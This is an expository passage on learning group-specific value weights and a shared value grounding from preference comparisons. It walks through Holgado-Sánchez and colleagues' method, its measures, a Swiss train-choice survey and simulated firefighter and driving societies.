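Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole mix of types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result, that pairwise comparisons are not enough and people have to rank at least three options. The two results rest on different assumptions, but a ranking of three options also provides several comparisons from the same person, so both support collecting more than one comparison per person.

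In their 2025 study of societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn one grounding for everybody and a separate set of weights for each group. They assume that everyone agrees on which train is more comfortable, for example, but not on how much comfort matters. In low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes, a varied population similarly shares a small set of basic reward functions. But this method derives those functions from people's preferences and doesn't tie them to named values.

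Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge a solution by three measures, each between 0 and 1:

- *Coherence* is the share of people's single-value comparisons that the shared grounding reproduces, averaged over people and values.
- *Representativeness* is the share of a person's overall comparisons that the weights of that person's group reproduce, averaged over people.
- *Conciseness* is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups' value systems give different answers. A value near 0 means that two groups are practically the same and could merge.

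Giving each person a separate group would maximise representativeness, but conciseness would usually be very low. The method therefore maximises the ratio of conciseness to the share of answers the solution gets wrong (1 minus representativeness). Coherence takes priority over both, because weights on badly grounded values would mean little.

The program alternates between assigning people to groups and refitting the model. Suppose four drivers' answers are best explained by efficiency weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program starts with two groups whose weights are 0.6 and 0.5. It assigns the first two drivers to the first group and the others to the second. Refitting changes the groups' weights to 0.85 and 0.25. Nobody switches groups in the next assignment, so the program stops.

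The real procedure assigns each person to the group whose weights reproduce most of that person's answers. The refitting step then adjusts the grounding and all the weights together to reduce errors on both kinds of comparison and make the two most similar groups less alike. Whenever coherence on a value drops below the best level reached so far, the program raises the penalty for errors on that value.

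Alternating like this can get stuck on a poor grouping. An outer loop therefore stores several solutions and repeatedly picks one to improve. Before improving it, the loop sometimes adds or removes a group and makes small random changes to the weights and grounding.

Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards can fail, because a grounding can match every single-value comparison and still leave no weights that reproduce the person's overall ranking. Suppose a person ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* overall, but *a*, *c*, *b* on the first value and *b*, *c*, *a* on the second. Let *a* score 1 and 0 on the two values, and *b* 0 and 1. If *c* scores 0.3 on both, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give *a*, *b* and *c* totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which match the overall ranking. If *c* instead scores 0.3 and 0.7, the order on each value is unchanged, but no weights work, because ranking *a*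 above *b* requires a larger weight on the first value, and *c* then scores higher than *b*.

### Swiss train passengers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train trips nine times, making 3,492 choices in all. Each trip had a travel time, a cost, a number of changes and a headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

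With a single group, representativeness was 0.807 and practically all the weight went to comfort. With three groups it rose to 0.845, and conciseness was 0.429. These are averages over ten runs:

| Group | People | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Representativeness | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.865 | fewer business trips (6%, against 9% overall) |
| 2 | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.797 | more business trips (23%) |
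| 3 | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 0.816 | more shopping trips (16%, against 8% overall) and lower incomes |

The last column is the best evidence that the groups are real, because the program wasn't given anyone's trip purpose or income. It is less clear that the groups differ in their values. Each person's nine choices all concerned the same kind of trip, so the data can't be used to distinguish someone who generally puts time first from someone who does so only when an employer is waiting.

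The researchers chose the number of groups partly by judgment. The program always used as many groups as they allowed, up to twelve. Two groups gave the best ratio, but their representativeness was only 0.815, hardly better than that of one group, so the researchers preferred three. The gain from one group to three is about a third of a choice per person. Some of that gain would probably appear even if everyone had the same priorities, since the program picks the best of three value systems for each person from nine answers.

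Another result suggests that disagreement between people wasn't the main problem. The researchers fitted one flexible reward function to everyone's choices, with no groups and no named values, and it reproduced 96.4% of them. Each person had compared different trips, so a flexible function could easily fit them all. Still, most of the 19% of choices that the single set of weights got wrong may reflect the limits of a weighted sum of these three values rather than differences between people. The flexible function's coherence was around 0.5 or lower, so it can't be used to describe anyone's values.

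The heavy weight on comfort also needs careful interpretation, because nobody asked the passengers which trip was more comfortable. The researchers worked out the single-value answers from the timetable, counting a trip as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In 28% of pairs, one trip had fewer changes but the other had a shorter headway, so nothing constrained how the program scored comfort. The researchers suspect that it scored comfort in these pairs to match passengers' overall choices. If so, the comfort score partly reflects those choices, and its weight of 0.92 is hard to interpret. The reported coherence of 1.0 shows that the program learned the researchers' definitions, not that passengers shared them.

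### Groups that compare trajectories

With trajectories, a fixed set of comparisons is not enough, as the endless rallies in Pong showed. In the 2026 extension, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues keep asking for new comparisons during training. The program first runs the earlier method on a fixed set of comparisons until representativeness and coherence on every value reach 0.85. It then trains one policy that takes value weights as an input, so it can act for any group.

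At regular intervals, the program picks people at random and has them compare pairs of recent trajectories, both overall and on each value. It reassigns people to groups, refits the grounding and the weights, and merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value. The agent continues training on the updated rewards.

The researchers tested this on two simulated societies. The first has 15 firefighters, three for each of five value systems. The second has 28 people, two for each of 14 value systems, who judge a car's driving on achievement, safety and comfort. The researchers compared their method with Mu and colleagues', which uses judgments made under stated weights. Mu and colleagues' method doesn't form groups, so the researchers gave it a list of evenly spaced weights and assigned each person to the best match. The scores come from held-out comparisons and are averaged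 over ten runs.

| | Firefighters, rival | Firefighters, new method | Car, rival | Car, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Lowest coherence on any value | 0.863 | 0.951 | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Groups found | 2 to 4 | 4 or 5 | 5 to 9 | 4 to 6 |

The new method did better in both societies, and clearly better for the firefighters. For the car, its lead of 0.018 is small, though variation between runs would not easily explain it. The method's grounding for comfort also got a quarter of the comfort comparisons wrong. The overall predictions can still be right 91% of the time, but the weight on comfort is then a poor measure of how much people care about comfort.

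The policies were less accurate than the predictions. A policy lies on the *Pareto frontier* if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. All the simulated firefighters' ideal policies were on it, but only 47.1% of the learned group policies were, compared with 40.8% for the rival method. The misses were usually small. With the weights on which they did worst, the learned policies fell short of the best total by 0.17 points on average, compared with 1.24 for the rival method. Totals on the frontier range from roughly 4.5 to 7.5 for professionalism and roughly 4 to 5.4 for proximity. Both methods' policies varied considerably from run to run.

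The firefighter test required more answers than real people could give. Every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps, the program asked 11 of the 15 simulated people about 300 pairs each. That comes to about 1.3 million judged pairs, or 88,000 per person, with three answers per pair. The heart-transplant survey needed only about 40 questions per person. The researchers acknowledge that real applications would need far fewer questions than the firefighter test.

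### When people mean different things by a value

All the simulated people shared one true grounding, so these tests could not show what happens when people understand a value differently. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, compare work rotas and both give efficiency and fairness a weight of 0.5 each. For Ana, fairness means dividing the workload equally. For Ben, it means balanced give and take, so he finds it fair for quicker workers to take on more and get more in return, which is also efficient. For simplicity, let Ben's fairness score be the average of the equality and efficiency scores. The first rota scores 0.4 higher than the second on efficiency and 0.6 lower on equality.

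| First rota compared with second | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Fairness, as each understands it | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total with equal weights | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| Choice | second rota | first rota |

A program that uses Ana's meaning for both colleagues will infer that Ben's weights are 0.75 on efficiency and 0.25 on fairness. Those weights reproduce every overall choice Ben could make, so no number of overall comparisons would reveal the mistake. The program would put them in different groups and report that Ben cares half as much about fairness as Ana does, although they care about it equally.

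Single-value comparisons can expose this difference in meaning. If one rota is better than another by 0.4 on efficiency and worse by 0.2 on equality, Ana will call it less fair and Ben will call it fairer. No shared grounding can agree with both, so coherence falls. But coherence is an average, so it can hide a minority. If one person in ten shares Ben's meaning and disagrees with the grounding on 30% of fairness comparisons, coherence on fairness falls only to 0.97. The firefighters' groundings scored no higher than that, between 0.95 and 0.97, even though everyone meant the same thing. Researchers should therefore check each person's coherence and whether those with low scores disagree with the grounding in the same way.

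Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that multicultural societies may not share a grounding, and they suggest learning separate groundings in future work. Separate groundings would describe Ben correctly, but people's weights would no longer be on a common scale, since 0.5 on Ana's fairness and 0.5 on Ben's are weights on different things. Groups with different groundings can still be compared by what they would trade in measurable terms, such as how many extra minutes on a train they would accept to save ten francs.
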